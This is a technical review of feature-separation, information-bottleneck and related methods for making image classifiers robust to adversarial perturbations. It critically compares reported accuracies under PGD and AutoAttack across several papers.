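The robust part is $f^+=m\cdot f$ and the non-robust part is $f^-=(1-m)\cdot f$, so the two add up to $f$. At test time, FSR sets $g_1$ and $g_2$ to the same constant, so they cancel and $m=1/(1+e^{-10r})$.

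Take two activations that both have the value 5, one with a fairly high score and one with a fairly low score:

| Score r | q | Mask m at test time | Share in $f^+$ | Share in $f^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 4.91 | 0.09 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4.76 |

During training, the noise can outweigh the score. If $g_1-g_2$ is −1.7, the first activation's mask value is $1/(1+e^{13})$, about 0.000002, and the activation goes to the non-robust part. The mask value is above one half in a fraction q of the draws, so the first activation goes to the robust part 60% of the time and the second 43% of the time. At test time, however, the first goes almost entirely to the robust part and the second almost entirely to the non-robust part.

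At this temperature, small differences in score are enough to produce a nearly binary mask, so such a mask is not evidence that a network's activations fall into two distinct groups. Jang and colleagues explain that low temperatures make the choice close to all-or-nothing but the gradients erratic. A higher temperature would give softer masks and steadier gradients.

### What counts as non-robust

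Nothing so far ties the scores to robustness. That is the job of the separation loss. During training, a small auxiliary classifier looks at each part by itself and returns class probabilities, $p^+$ from the robust part and $p^-$ from the non-robust part. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=-\log p^+(y)-\log p^-(y'),$$

where y is the correct class and y′ is the wrong class to which the full network gives the highest score. If the network has already made a mistake, y′ is the class it chose. If the network is right, y′ is the runner-up.

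Suppose the picture shows a dog and the network's most likely mistake is "cat". If the auxiliary classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 from $f^+$ and "cat" a probability of 0.6 from $f^-$, the loss is 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73. If $f^-$ also points to "dog" and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.43. The Separation Net can lower the loss by moving evidence for "dog" out of $f^-$ and evidence for "cat" into it.

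The sorting rule is easiest to see in a simplified case with two classes, "dog" (the correct one) and "cat", and a linear auxiliary classifier, in which each activation adds its value times a weight to each class's score. An activation of 2 with weights 0.3 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat" adds 0.6 to the dog score and 1.6 to the cat score. Lowering its mask value always lowers the loss, whatever the rest of the mask looks like, so the activation belongs in the non-robust part. The same holds for every activation that adds more to the cat score than to the dog score. FSR's auxiliary classifier has more than one layer and more than two classes, so its rule is less simple, but training still pushes activations that support the most likely wrong class into the non-robust part.

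This definition differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues. Their useful non-robust features support the correct class on clean pictures, so the separation loss favours putting them in the robust part there. The two definitions agree better on attacked pictures, where the likeliest mistake is often the class that the attack has pushed towards. FSR trains on such pictures, made using ten-step PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. But no term in the loss compares an activation before and after an attack, so in a picture of a dog, evidence for "cat" counts as non-robust whether it comes from an attack or from the dog's pointed ears.

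Replacing y′, the most likely mistake, with a uniform target preserves most of the gain in robustness. Kim, Cho and colleagues tested this in their *Supplementary Materials*, where the uniform target trains the auxiliary classifier to give equal probability to every class when given only $f^-$. They counted a CIFAR-10 picture as correct only if the network withstood FGSM, PGD attacks of two lengths and a CW attack. By that measure, accuracy was 45.51% with plain adversarial training, 47.90% with the uniform target and 48.34% with the most likely mistake. Accuracy on clean pictures was 85.16% with the uniform target and 81.46% with the most likely mistake.

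### Correcting the non-robust part

A second small network, the Recalibration Net R, takes $f^-$ and returns a correction for each activation. FSR multiplies this by the complement of the mask, so that it mostly affects activations with low scores:

$$\tilde f^-=f^-+(1-m)\cdot R(f^-).$$

The same auxiliary classifier then takes the corrected part as input, and a recalibration loss, $-\log\tilde p^-(y)$, trains R so that the classifier predicts the correct class. The total loss is the usual adversarial-training loss plus the separation and recalibration losses, each with a weight of 1.

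The head receives $f^++\tilde f^-$. Because $f^+$ and $f^-$ add up to f, this is the same as

$$f+(1-m)\cdot R(f^-).$$

FSR thus keeps the whole original feature map and adds a correction to it. In the example above, if R returns 2 for both activations, the high-scoring one rises from 5 to 5.04 and the low-scoring one from 5 to 6.91. If R ends in a ReLU, as the paper describes, its output is never negative, so it can add evidence for the correct class but cannot reduce any activation that supports the wrong class.

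An extra network trained to add evidence for the correct class might help even without the split. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone reached 44.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding the full module raised this to 46.41%. When Kim, Cho and colleagues removed the separation stage and recalibrated the entire feature map, they got 45.47%, which kept more than half of the gain. Keeping the separation but passing only $f^+$ to the head gave 44.96%. The split therefore contributes, but the overall improvement is only weak evidence that it found the right activations.

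### The gain and its cost

Accuracy under AutoAttack improves by 2.3 points, but accuracy on clean pictures drops from 85.02% to 81.46%. The module adds about 1.3 million parameters to the network's 11.2 million and lengthens a training epoch only from 114 seconds to 120.

Kim, Cho and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to clean pictures having no deliberate disruption, so that a module looking for malicious activations in them may discard useful ones. Using the most likely mistake as the target seems a better explanation, because the version with the uniform target also splits and corrects clean pictures but lost no accuracy.

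The drop also depends on the kind of adversarial training. TRADES is a variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures, and MART gives extra weight to pictures that the network gets wrong. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean, without FSR | Clean, with FSR | AutoAttack, without FSR | AutoAttack, with FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
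| Standard adversarial training | 85.02% | 81.46% | 44.11% | 46.41% |
| TRADES | 86.31% | 84.49% | 46.81% | 48.45% |
| MART | 82.73% | 83.28% | 44.27% | 46.55% |

TRADES without any module beats standard adversarial training with FSR in both respects, so changing the training loss achieves as much as adding the module. FSR also improves TRADES, so combining the two is still useful.

The gain varies with the attack. Under 20-step PGD, FSR raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training by 4.25 points, nearly twice the gain under AutoAttack. The paper's headline figure of 8.57 points is also for 20-step PGD, with TRADES and VGG-16 on SVHN. In that setting, the gain falls to 4.83 points when the network has to withstand all four of the paper's standard attacks. Gradient masking is one possible reason for such gaps, but Kim, Cho and colleagues checked for its usual signs and found none.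 Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, and it reached zero when they removed the limit on the perturbation.

FSR's benefit is evidently less dependable than its 2023 results suggest. In June 2026 the developers of another module retrained FSR from its official code with the recommended settings. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.52 points when added to TRADES and 0.28 when added to MART, compared with 1.64 and 2.28 in the original paper. For the larger WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, adding FSR to standard adversarial training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.70% to 22.28%.

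### How a trained mask differs from fitted noise

Unlike the method of Kim, Lee and Ro, FSR uses labels only during training, where they enter all three of its losses. At test time the Separation Net takes only the feature map as input, so it computes the mask for a test image without the correct label.

The Separation Net receives the whole feature map, so it can still predict the class itself and let through the activations that support its prediction. The auxiliary classifier could then infer the class partly from which activations are missing. A high accuracy for $f^+$ would then reflect how well the Separation Net predicts the class as well as the content of the activations it selected. This problem is milder than with a label supplied from outside, because the prediction can be wrong and an attacker can manipulate it.

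FSR also makes a finer split than the bottleneck method, which must assign each channel entirely to one part. FSR can put a channel's activation at one grid position in the robust part and its activation at the next position in the non-robust part. If a filter responds both to a dog's muzzle and to a disturbed patch of background, the mask can separate the two responses. But a single activation can still mix robust and non-robust evidence, as in Goh's example, and no mask over activations can separate the two.

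Perhaps the most important difference is that the bottleneck method examines a finished network, whereas FSR trains the module and the classifier together. The separation loss changes the earlier layers as well as the mask, so these layers can learn to produce activations that are easy to sort. A clean split would then result partly from the training. To find out how an existing network is organised, one would have to freeze it and train only the module.

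### Masks that divide the features in other ways

*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same techniques to split the feature map by spatial frequency, into fine detail (high frequency) and broad structure (low frequency). Neither part has to predict a wrong class. A fixed filter picks out the fine detail, a Gumbel-softmax turns the result into a mask, and a small network recalibrates the high-frequency part before adding it back. An extra loss keeps the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency mask values close to a chosen target.

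In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, standard adversarial training reached 51.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, FSR reached 53.03%, and the frequency-based module reached 53.76%. The frequency-based module also had slightly higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone (85.89% against 85.17%). Because two such different splits give similar gains, an increase in robustness does not show that either split matches a division already present in the network.

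The module from June 2026, which amplifies and attenuates activations, moves further away from separation. It also computes a Gumbel-softmax mask, but it combines the mask with the sizes of the activations to get a scaling amount s for each activation z. It then produces two versions of the feature map:

$$z_{\text{att}}=z(1-s),\qquad z_{\text{amp}}=z(1+s).$$

During training, a ranking loss trains the network to predict the correct class better from the attenuated version than from the amplified one. A second loss uses the amplified version as an example of what to avoid. At test time, the head receives only the attenuated version.

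These two versions are not a robust and a non-robust part. They add up to 2z, and each contains every activation at a different strength. The mask and its complement do still define two groups of activations, however, and the developers tested what happens when the head receives only one of them. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| What the head receives | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
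|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuated version (normal use) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Unscaled activations | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Amplified version | 84.16% | 50.38% | 45.92% |
| Only the activations the mask selects | 32.40% | 19.65% | 15.13% |
| Only the remaining activations | 85.04% | 51.02% | 46.55% |

In the last two rows, one group of activations carries nearly all the information useful for prediction, and the other carries little, even on clean images. About half of each group's correct predictions survive AutoAttack (47% for the selected activations and 55% for the rest), so the groups differ far more in how well they predict than in how fragile their predictions are. The module therefore divides the activations without separating robust ones from non-robust ones.

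In the table, a ResNet-18 trained without the module reached 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained with the module reached 46.72% with it switched off at test time, and attenuation added only 0.56 points. Under PGD, attenuation added 7.1 points. The developers' checks found no sign of gradient masking, but this difference suggests that attenuation mainly makes PGD less effective, and that most of the real improvement is in the weights learned alongside the module.

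## Can a network be trained so that the two parts come out already separated?

FSR adds a sorting module to a classifier, but other methods make separation a goal of training the whole network, so that the encoder (the layers that turn a picture into features) learns to keep different kinds of information apart. As with FSR, we learn little about ordinary networks from these methods, but we can use them to test whether two separate parts can exist in one network and whether keeping them apart makes the network harder to fool.

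### A mask over the last layer

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, October 2025) is the most explicit method of this kind. It splits the encoder's output, a vector $z$ of activations called latent units, before the final linear layer. Each unit $j$ has a mask value $\beta_j$ between 0 and 1. The "salient" part is $z_s=\beta\odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and the "non-salient" part is $z_n=(1-\beta)\odot z$. The final layer receives only $z_s$. The same mask is used for the whole dataset, so a unit belongs to the same part for every picture.

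The loss adds four terms to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{ce}\,\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_s\mathcal L_s+\lambda_n\mathcal L_n+\rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_s)+\rho_n\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_n).$$

The terms $\mathcal L_s$ and $\mathcal L_n$ are clustering losses. If $\mu_k$ is the average of z over class k, whose pictures form the set $C_k$, and μ is the average over all pictures, then

$$\mathcal L_s=\sum_k\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert\beta\odot(z_i-\mu_k)\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal L_n=\sum_i\lVert(1-\beta)\odot(z_i-\mu)\rVert^2 .$$

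The first loss pulls each picture's salient part towards the average for its class. The second pulls the non-salient parts of all pictures towards a single average, whatever their class.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, and it is easier to estimate than mutual information. For a batch of n pictures, one fills an n × n table $K_x$ with the similarity of every pair of pictures and a second table $K_z$ with the similarity of their features. The similarity function, called a kernel, is typically 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. The estimate is

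$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_xHK_zH),$$

where H subtracts the row and column averages and tr adds up the diagonal. It is large when pictures that resemble each other also have similar features. Take four pictures that combine a cat or a dog with bright or dark lighting, and let the similarity be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A unit that encodes the animal has an HSIC of 4/9 with the label, and a unit that encodes the lighting has an HSIC of 0.

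The penalty on HSIC(X, Z_s) therefore removes detail about the picture from the salient part, while the penalty on HSIC(Y, Z_n) removes the class from the non-salient part.

Training alternates between the network and the mask. For one pass through the data, gradient descent updates the network while the mask stays fixed. Then the network stays fixed and the mask moves towards the values that minimise the two clustering losses. Let $T_j$ be the total squared deviation of unit j from its overall average, and $W_j$ its squared deviation from the class averages. The unit contributes $\lambda_s\beta_j^2W_j+\lambda_n(1-\beta_j)^2T_j$ to the loss, and setting the slope to zero gives

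$$\beta_j=\frac{\lambda_nT_j}{\lambda_sW_j+\lambda_nT_j}.$$

After training, units with a value above 0.5 count as salient. A unit can fall below 0.5 only if $W_j/T_j$, the share of its variance that remains within classes, exceeds $\lambda_n/\lambda_s$, the ratio of two weights that the user chooses. Since $W_j$ is never larger than $T_j$, no unit can fall below 0.5 when the weights are equal. With $\lambda_s=1$ and $\lambda_n=0.25$, a unit has a value of 0.71 if its within-class share is 10%, 0.33 if it is 50% and 0.21 if it is 95%. The unit with a 50% share goes into the non-salient part even though the class explains half of its variance.

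One advantage of the rule over the threshold in the channel-noise method is that the mask value does not depend on a unit's scale, because multiplying the unit by 10 raises $W_j$ and $T_j$ by the same factor.

Miklautz and colleagues report that the mask values usually end up near 0 or 1. As with FSR, this is weak evidence of a natural division, because training reinforces whatever division the mask starts to make. $\mathcal L_s$ shrinks the within-class variance of high-scoring units, which raises their scores further, and the HSIC penalty removes class information from low-scoring units.

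This procedure does not use adversarial attacks. The mask separates units that track the class from units that don't, so a useful but non-robust feature can end up in the salient part. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit: the method cannot tell a feature from its context when the feature always appears in that context.

### What the robustness theorem bounds

The link to robustness comes from a theorem. Let h(x) be the network's class scores for picture x, and let δ(x) be any perturbation with an $L_2$ size of at most r, which may differ from picture to picture. Then

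$$\mathbb E_x\lVert h(x+\delta(x))-h(x)\rVert_2\le\frac{rRB\sqrt{ks}\,(LR+\lVert f(0)\rVert_2)}{\sigma^2K_{\mathcal F}K_{\mathcal G}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x,z_s)+o(r).$$

Here k is the number of classes and s the number of salient units. L limits how fast the encoder f can change, and B limits the weights of the final layer. R and σ describe the size and spread of the inputs, and $K_{\mathcal F}$ and $K_{\mathcal G}$ are constants of the kernels. The term o(r) becomes negligible compared with r as r shrinks.

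The method controls the number of salient units and their dependence on the picture, which correspond to two quantities in the bound. Cutting the salient units from 512 to 128 would halve the main term if everything else stayed the same. But the theorem limits only the average change in the scores, so it allows large changes on some pictures and doesn't guarantee that any particular label stays the same. It also assumes that pictures follow a truncated normal distribution, which photographs do not.

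A more basic problem is that the theorem's assumptions, as stated, contradict each other. They require a family of functions that can approximate every continuous function, but they also set a single finite limit on the size of all functions in the family, and continuous functions can be arbitrarily large. The theorem is better read as a motivation for the loss than as a guarantee about a trained network.

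### Ignoring a region and resisting a perturbation

Miklautz and colleagues first tested H-SPLID on pictures made of two handwritten digits side by side. The label was the left digit, so the right one was irrelevant. They then used PGD to attack only the right digit, with a limit of 1.0, the full range of pixel values. The attack reduced a small network's accuracy from 96.86% to 31.76% with ordinary training, and from 97.14% to 87.46% with H-SPLID.

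The non-salient part alone scored 8.57%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. That fits the intended division, but it does not show that this part describes the right digit, because a part that carried no information would also score at chance. Both loss terms that act on the non-salient part reach their minimum when it is constant, and no term requires it to preserve anything about the picture.

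This test measures which region of the picture the network uses, while robustness in the earlier sections is about how sensitive the network is to small changes within the regions it uses. The attacker here can repaint the right digit completely but cannot touch the left one. A network that ignored the right half would therefore pass perfectly, even if a tiny change to the left digit could fool it. A network could also resist every small change to the whole picture and still fail when someone replaces the right digit with another.

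For the second property, the relevant experiment is an attack on whole photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras from the COCO collection. The networks were ResNet-18s trained without attacked pictures, and the $L_\infty$ limit was 2/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 98.1% | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| HBaR (HSIC penalties, no split) | 97.1% | 41.9% | 25.2% |
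| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 58.9% | 48.8% |

H-SPLID evidently does more than make the network ignore backgrounds. But the limit is only a quarter of the usual 8/255, and guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy. The PGD attack also cannot make fine adjustments, because its step size, 0.0156, is about twice the limit. The AutoAttack figure comes from the version meant for randomised defences, which leaves out the gradient-free attack.

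Another comparison suggests that the clustering losses and the HSIC dependence penalties reinforce each other. In a separate PGD test on the same photographs, accuracy was 35.29% with cross-entropy alone, 44.12% with the clustering losses, 45.87% with the HSIC penalties and 58.44% with both. The combined gain of 23 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, about 19.

H-SPLID's benefit outside adversarial attacks is smaller but easier to interpret. A ResNet-50 trained with H-SPLID correctly classified 59.5% of test pictures that showed objects pasted onto backgrounds from random other classes, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training. On unaltered pictures, the figures were 76.7% and 74.0%.

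### Separate encoders

An encoder, unlike a mask, can recombine units, so it could in principle separate robust and non-robust evidence that is mixed within a single unit. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, where they criticize the channel-noise method because they consider the channels it selects impure.

Their model passes the output of a shared feature extractor to three encoders. They treat clean and attacked pictures as two domains, meaning two sources of data with systematic differences, and divide the features into robust, non-robust and domain-specific parts. Training uses PGD examples, and each part has its own task:

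- The robust encoder has to produce similar features for a picture and its attacked version. The loss $1-|z_r\cdot z_r'|/(\lVert z_r\rVert\,\lVert z_r'\rVert)$ penalises the angle between the two, where the prime marks the attacked version. A classifier must also return the correct class from both.
- The non-robust encoder has to support the correct class on the clean picture and a wrong one on the attacked picture. For the attacked version, training reverses the encoder's gradient, so each update increases the cross-entropy.
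- The domain-specific encoder has to reveal whether the picture is clean or attacked. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the other two encoders learn to mislead it.

A KL penalty between each pair of parts discourages overlap. A reconstruction loss requires the three parts together to recover the original features, so the network cannot discard information as it can in H-SPLID.

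This training does separate the two parts, but it also determines in advance how they behave. The non-robust part predicts a wrong class under attack because the loss trains it to, so its failure is not evidence that an ordinary network contains such a part, or that the part causes the ordinary network's errors. Wang and colleagues report how well the robust part classifies pictures, but not how well the non-robust part does.

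AFD (Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement), which Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, introduced in January 2024, is a lighter design. It starts from a network with ordinary training and fine-tunes it on attacked pictures for 20 epochs. Two linear blocks take the same last-layer features g(x′) of an attacked picture x′ and return an "intrinsic" part $f_1=D_1g(x')$ and a "confused" part $f_2=D_2g(x')$. If ω is the final classifier, the losses are

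$$\mathcal L_1=\mathrm{CE}(\omega f_2,y'),\qquad \mathcal L_2=-\mathcal D(f_1,f_2),\qquad \mathcal L_3=\mathrm{CE}(\omega f_1,y)+\gamma\,\mathcal D(f_1,g_0(x)).$$

Here y is the correct class, y′ is the wrong class that scores highest from $f_1$, and $\mathcal D$ is an angular distance. The first loss trains $D_2$ alone to predict y′, much as FSR's separation loss does. The second pushes $f_1$ away from $f_2$. The third trains $f_1$ to predict y and keeps it close to $g_0(x)$, the original network's features for the clean picture.

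The two parts need not contain different information. For ResNet-18, each block is a 512 × 512 matrix. Such a matrix is usually invertible, and if it is, all the original features can be recovered from either part alone. AFD has no reconstruction or independence requirement to divide the information between them. Training pushed the confused part towards wrong classes on attacked pictures, but it still classified 36% to 63% of clean pictures correctly across eight combinations of network and dataset. After training, AFD discards $D_2$ and multiplies $D_1$ into the final classifier, so the finished network contains no split.

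On CIFAR-10, the two methods compare with their baselines as follows. The PGD attacks have 20 steps, and the Zhou and colleagues rows are for ResNet-18:

| Study | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial training | 86.19% | 45.57% | 44.04% |
| | TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 52.70% |
| | Three encoders | 83.52% | 57.97% | 53.64% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 83.93% | 51.40% | 45.48% |
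| | TRADES | 82.37% | 53.27% | 48.52% |
| | AFD | 84.88% | 52.70% | 47.40% |

The three-encoder model is 5.2 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD but only 0.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack. When Wang and colleagues trained it with a different attack loss, its accuracy rose to 63.28% under PGD but fell to 48.30% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

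AFD's main advantage on ResNet-18 is speed. It took about 1,510 seconds in total, compared with 4,440 for standard adversarial training. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, it was also more accurate than TRADES, both on clean pictures (88.08% against 85.68%) and under AutoAttack (51.62% against 49.22%). The split accounts for little of AFD's robustness. In the ResNet-18 experiments, fine-tuning with only the alignment to the original network's features reached 46.81% under AutoAttack, and adding the two-block split raised this by 0.59 points.

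The domain-specific part of the three-encoder model can also help detect attacks. Its discriminator recognised 99.86% of attacked pictures and every clean one, so Wang and colleagues could send clean pictures to an ordinary network. This raised clean accuracy from 83.52% to 96.20% and lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.09 points. But these attacks appear to target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the discriminator would try to fool it too, and the robustness of the combined system would then be limited by that of the discriminator.

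### Compression without a second part

Bottleneck training compresses the representation and returns no second part for anyone to inspect, so to call the lost information "non-robust" is an interpretation.

*IB-RAR* is a borderline case, because it combines compression with a mask. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, train a network with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}+\alpha\sum_l I(X,T_l)-\beta\sum_l I(Y,T_l),$$

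where $T_l$ is the output of layer l and HSIC stands in for the mutual information I. They then rank the channels of the last convolutional layer by their dependence on the label and set the lowest 5% to zero. One of their reasons for choosing that layer is the finding by Kim, Lee and Ro that its non-robust channels lower accuracy.

However, the filter uses a different criterion for non-robustness. It removes channels that carry little information about the class, so it would keep a channel that is highly predictive but fragile.

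Without adversarial training, the filter had very different effects on two networks. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD:

| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and filter | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Bottleneck loss | 12.39% | 3.85% |
| Bottleneck loss and filter | 35.86% | 5.37% |

Removing 5% of channels nearly tripled VGG-16's accuracy, but only after bottleneck training. Removing channels made little difference in ResNet-18, so the filter does not identify a shared source of fragility in the two networks. Xu and colleagues concede that bottleneck methods alone cannot match adversarial training. When they added their method to adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.45% to 45.09% for VGG-16 and from 45.21% to 45.55% for ResNet-18.

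Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, applied compression to text. They placed a bottleneck layer between BERT, a pretrained language model, and the classifier that reads its output. The loss is cross-entropy plus a KL penalty, as in the variational bottleneck. They tested it on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with others of similar meaning. When the attack could change at most 15% of the words, accuracy was 37.6% with the bottleneck and 25.3% without. With no limit on changed words, the figures were 21.1% and 5.6%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences was about 93% with or without the bottleneck.

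Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this gain, because TextFooler chooses words based on changes in the output probabilities and does not need gradients. The experiment shows that a narrower representation (100 numbers per sentence) was harder to manipulate, but it does not show what the layer removed or identify any non-robust features.

The most recent work uses the word "bottleneck" in a sense even further from its original meaning. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, July 2026) trains a "student" network to imitate two "teachers", a robust one trained adversarially and a clean one trained in the ordinary way. The student learns from the robust teacher's output probabilities on attacked pictures and from the clean teacher's on clean pictures. A further loss, which replaces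 the compression term, matches the student's internal features to those of the teachers. The method estimates no mutual information and adds no noise.

Their joint version, in which the student copies features from both teachers, reached 84.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 51.89% under AutoAttack. It extends a single-teacher method by Kuang and colleagues (2023), which reached 83.25% and 51.81% with the same training settings. So the second teacher improved clean accuracy slightly and left robustness almost unchanged. The student also trains on attacked pictures throughout. Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness in such methods comes from adversarial training and that imitation only transfers it. These results therefore can't show that compression makes a network robust.

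### How robust bottleneck networks are under strong attack

In 2016, Alemi and colleagues found that their bottleneck networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021), which Alemi co-wrote, re-examined this claim and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect, probably because of gradient masking.

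On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than chance. Some bottleneck networks did better under FGSM, which means that the attack had followed their gradients and missed the damaging changes. Korshunova and colleagues then ran 40-step PGD at a limit of 0.2, restarting it from different random points, and accuracy fell to zero with enough restarts.

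On CIFAR-10 they tested a related method, the conditional entropy bottleneck, whose reference distribution depends on the class. Under 20-step PGD with one start, some ordinary networks with no defence scored above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training, so the test was unreliable. A stronger combination of AutoAttack and another multi-step attack reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to 0%. The best bottleneck network kept 15.8%, and results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

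Bottleneck training may therefore help a little, though Korshunova and colleagues call their evidence on this inconclusive, and 15.8% is far below what adversarial training achieves. Their results also cast doubt on the 35.86% that *IB-RAR* reached without adversarial training, since that figure comes from ten-step PGD. Xu and colleagues also attacked this network using their full training loss. That lowered its accuracy, but not to the level of a network trained with cross-entropy alone.

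A simpler experiment by Korshunova and colleagues bears directly on whether compression selects robust features. The task has labels +1 and −1 and two input features. The first feature lies between 0 and 10 for one label and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label and a small change rarely flips it. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would transmit one bit, the sign of the first feature, and ignore the second.

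The trained bottleneck used both features, although the robust one was also the better predictor and should have been easy to select. Shifting the second feature by 1 was enough to cause errors. Korshunova and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the optimiser, the approximate objective or the conflict between its terms.

### Weak features and noise

Compression can also remove too much. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the KL penalty puts the same pressure on every dimension of the representation. Strong features survive because they improve the prediction a lot, but weak features that would help on new data are hard to distinguish from noise, so the penalty suppresses them along with the noise.

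With unlimited data this need not happen, because pure noise carries no information about the label and an ideal bottleneck would drop it at any positive β. In a small sample, however, a noise feature can appear by coincidence to carry as much information about the label as a weak but real feature. Suppose each appears to carry 0.05 bits and takes 1 bit to store. A β of 0.1 then removes both and a β of 0.03 keeps both, and no single β can keep the real feature while removing the noise.

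Ning and colleagues respond by keeping the second part. One encoder extracts features for the task, and another extracts what they call noise. A predictor must return the label from both sets of features, which prevents the second encoder from producing random numbers unrelated to the input. A discriminator compares pairs of task and noise features from the same input with pairs that mix features from different inputs. The encoders learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, which pushes the two parts towards statistical independence. The noise part then goes into another block of the same design to extract useful features that the first block missed, and the final prediction uses the task features from every block.

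The word "adversarial" in the title refers to this contest between encoders and discriminator. The experiments measure generalisation from small datasets and do not include attacks on the inputs. When predicting concrete strength from 30 training examples, the method explained 53% of the variance in the test data, compared with 27% for the variational bottleneck and 21% for an ordinary network. With 500 examples the order reversed, with the ordinary network explaining 89% and the method 83%. Removing the later blocks hurt performance more than any other change to the method, which supports the claim that the first block's "noise" contained useful features.

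## What do the recovered parts look like?

Accuracy does not show what a group of channels responds to, so Kim and colleagues turned the robust and non-robust parts into pictures. The results led them to dispute the well-known claim that people cannot recognise non-robust features. The pictures do show recognisable objects, but it is much less clear that this is due to the split, because adversarial training and the way the method chooses channels could each produce such pictures.

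### How feature visualisation works

Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. For a single channel k, the goal is

$$x'=\arg\max_x\,a_k(x),$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the channel's activation, usually averaged over its grid. The search starts from noise or an unrelated picture, keeps the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. If the channel responds to fur, the image should fill with fur.

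In a standard network, this search usually produces an image that looks like noise. Most versions therefore add regularisers, which favour natural-looking images. Kim and colleagues penalise fine detail and randomly transform the image during the search. Typical transformations are small shifts and rotations, which let a pattern build up only if it still activates the channel after the image has moved a little.

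These regularisers make the images easier to read, but they also remove fine, fragile patterns, which one might expect non-robust features to resemble. Ilyas and colleagues warned in 2019 that explanations built on a preference for readable images hide predictive features that standard networks use.

### Pictures of the two parts

To visualise an attacked picture, Kim and colleagues refit the noise to that picture's feature map. They produce one image for the whole feature map, one for the robust part and one for the non-robust part. They label each image with the class that the head predicts from those features.

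Kim and colleagues show the results for six pictures, two from each dataset, before and after three different attacks. One is a deer that the attacks make the network classify as a frog. After the attack, the whole feature map and the non-robust part each yield a picture of a frog, while the robust part yields a deer. In the same way, a 7 becomes a 1 and a mushroom becomes a gazelle. They conclude that both parts carry meaning that people can recognise, and that an attack strengthens the non-robust part until it dominates the whole.

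However, in all six cases the non-robust part already predicts, on the clean picture, the same wrong class that the attacks later produce. It also predicts that class in the two cases where an attack failed. The perturbation therefore did not put the frog there. A simpler reading is that the non-robust part contains the network's evidence for its most likely mistake, and that an untargeted attack, which can succeed with any wrong class, tends to push the picture towards that mistake.

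The examples are also unlikely to be typical. On clean house numbers, the non-robust part alone gives the right digit for 57% of pictures with VGG-16 and 70% with WideResNet-28-10, yet it gives the wrong digit for both house numbers in this set. Pictures for which an attack can change the prediction may be harder than average, which would partly explain the difference. But the non-robust part doesn't predict the true class for any picture in the set, so we can't see what that common case looks like.

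### Mixing the parts

Kim and colleagues also visualised mixtures of the two parts,

$$Z_{\text{int}}=\lambda Z_r+(1-\lambda)Z_{nr},$$

with λ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the share of the non-robust part grows, the image changes smoothly from the true class to the wrong one, for example from a deer to a bird. This happens for clean and attacked pictures alike.

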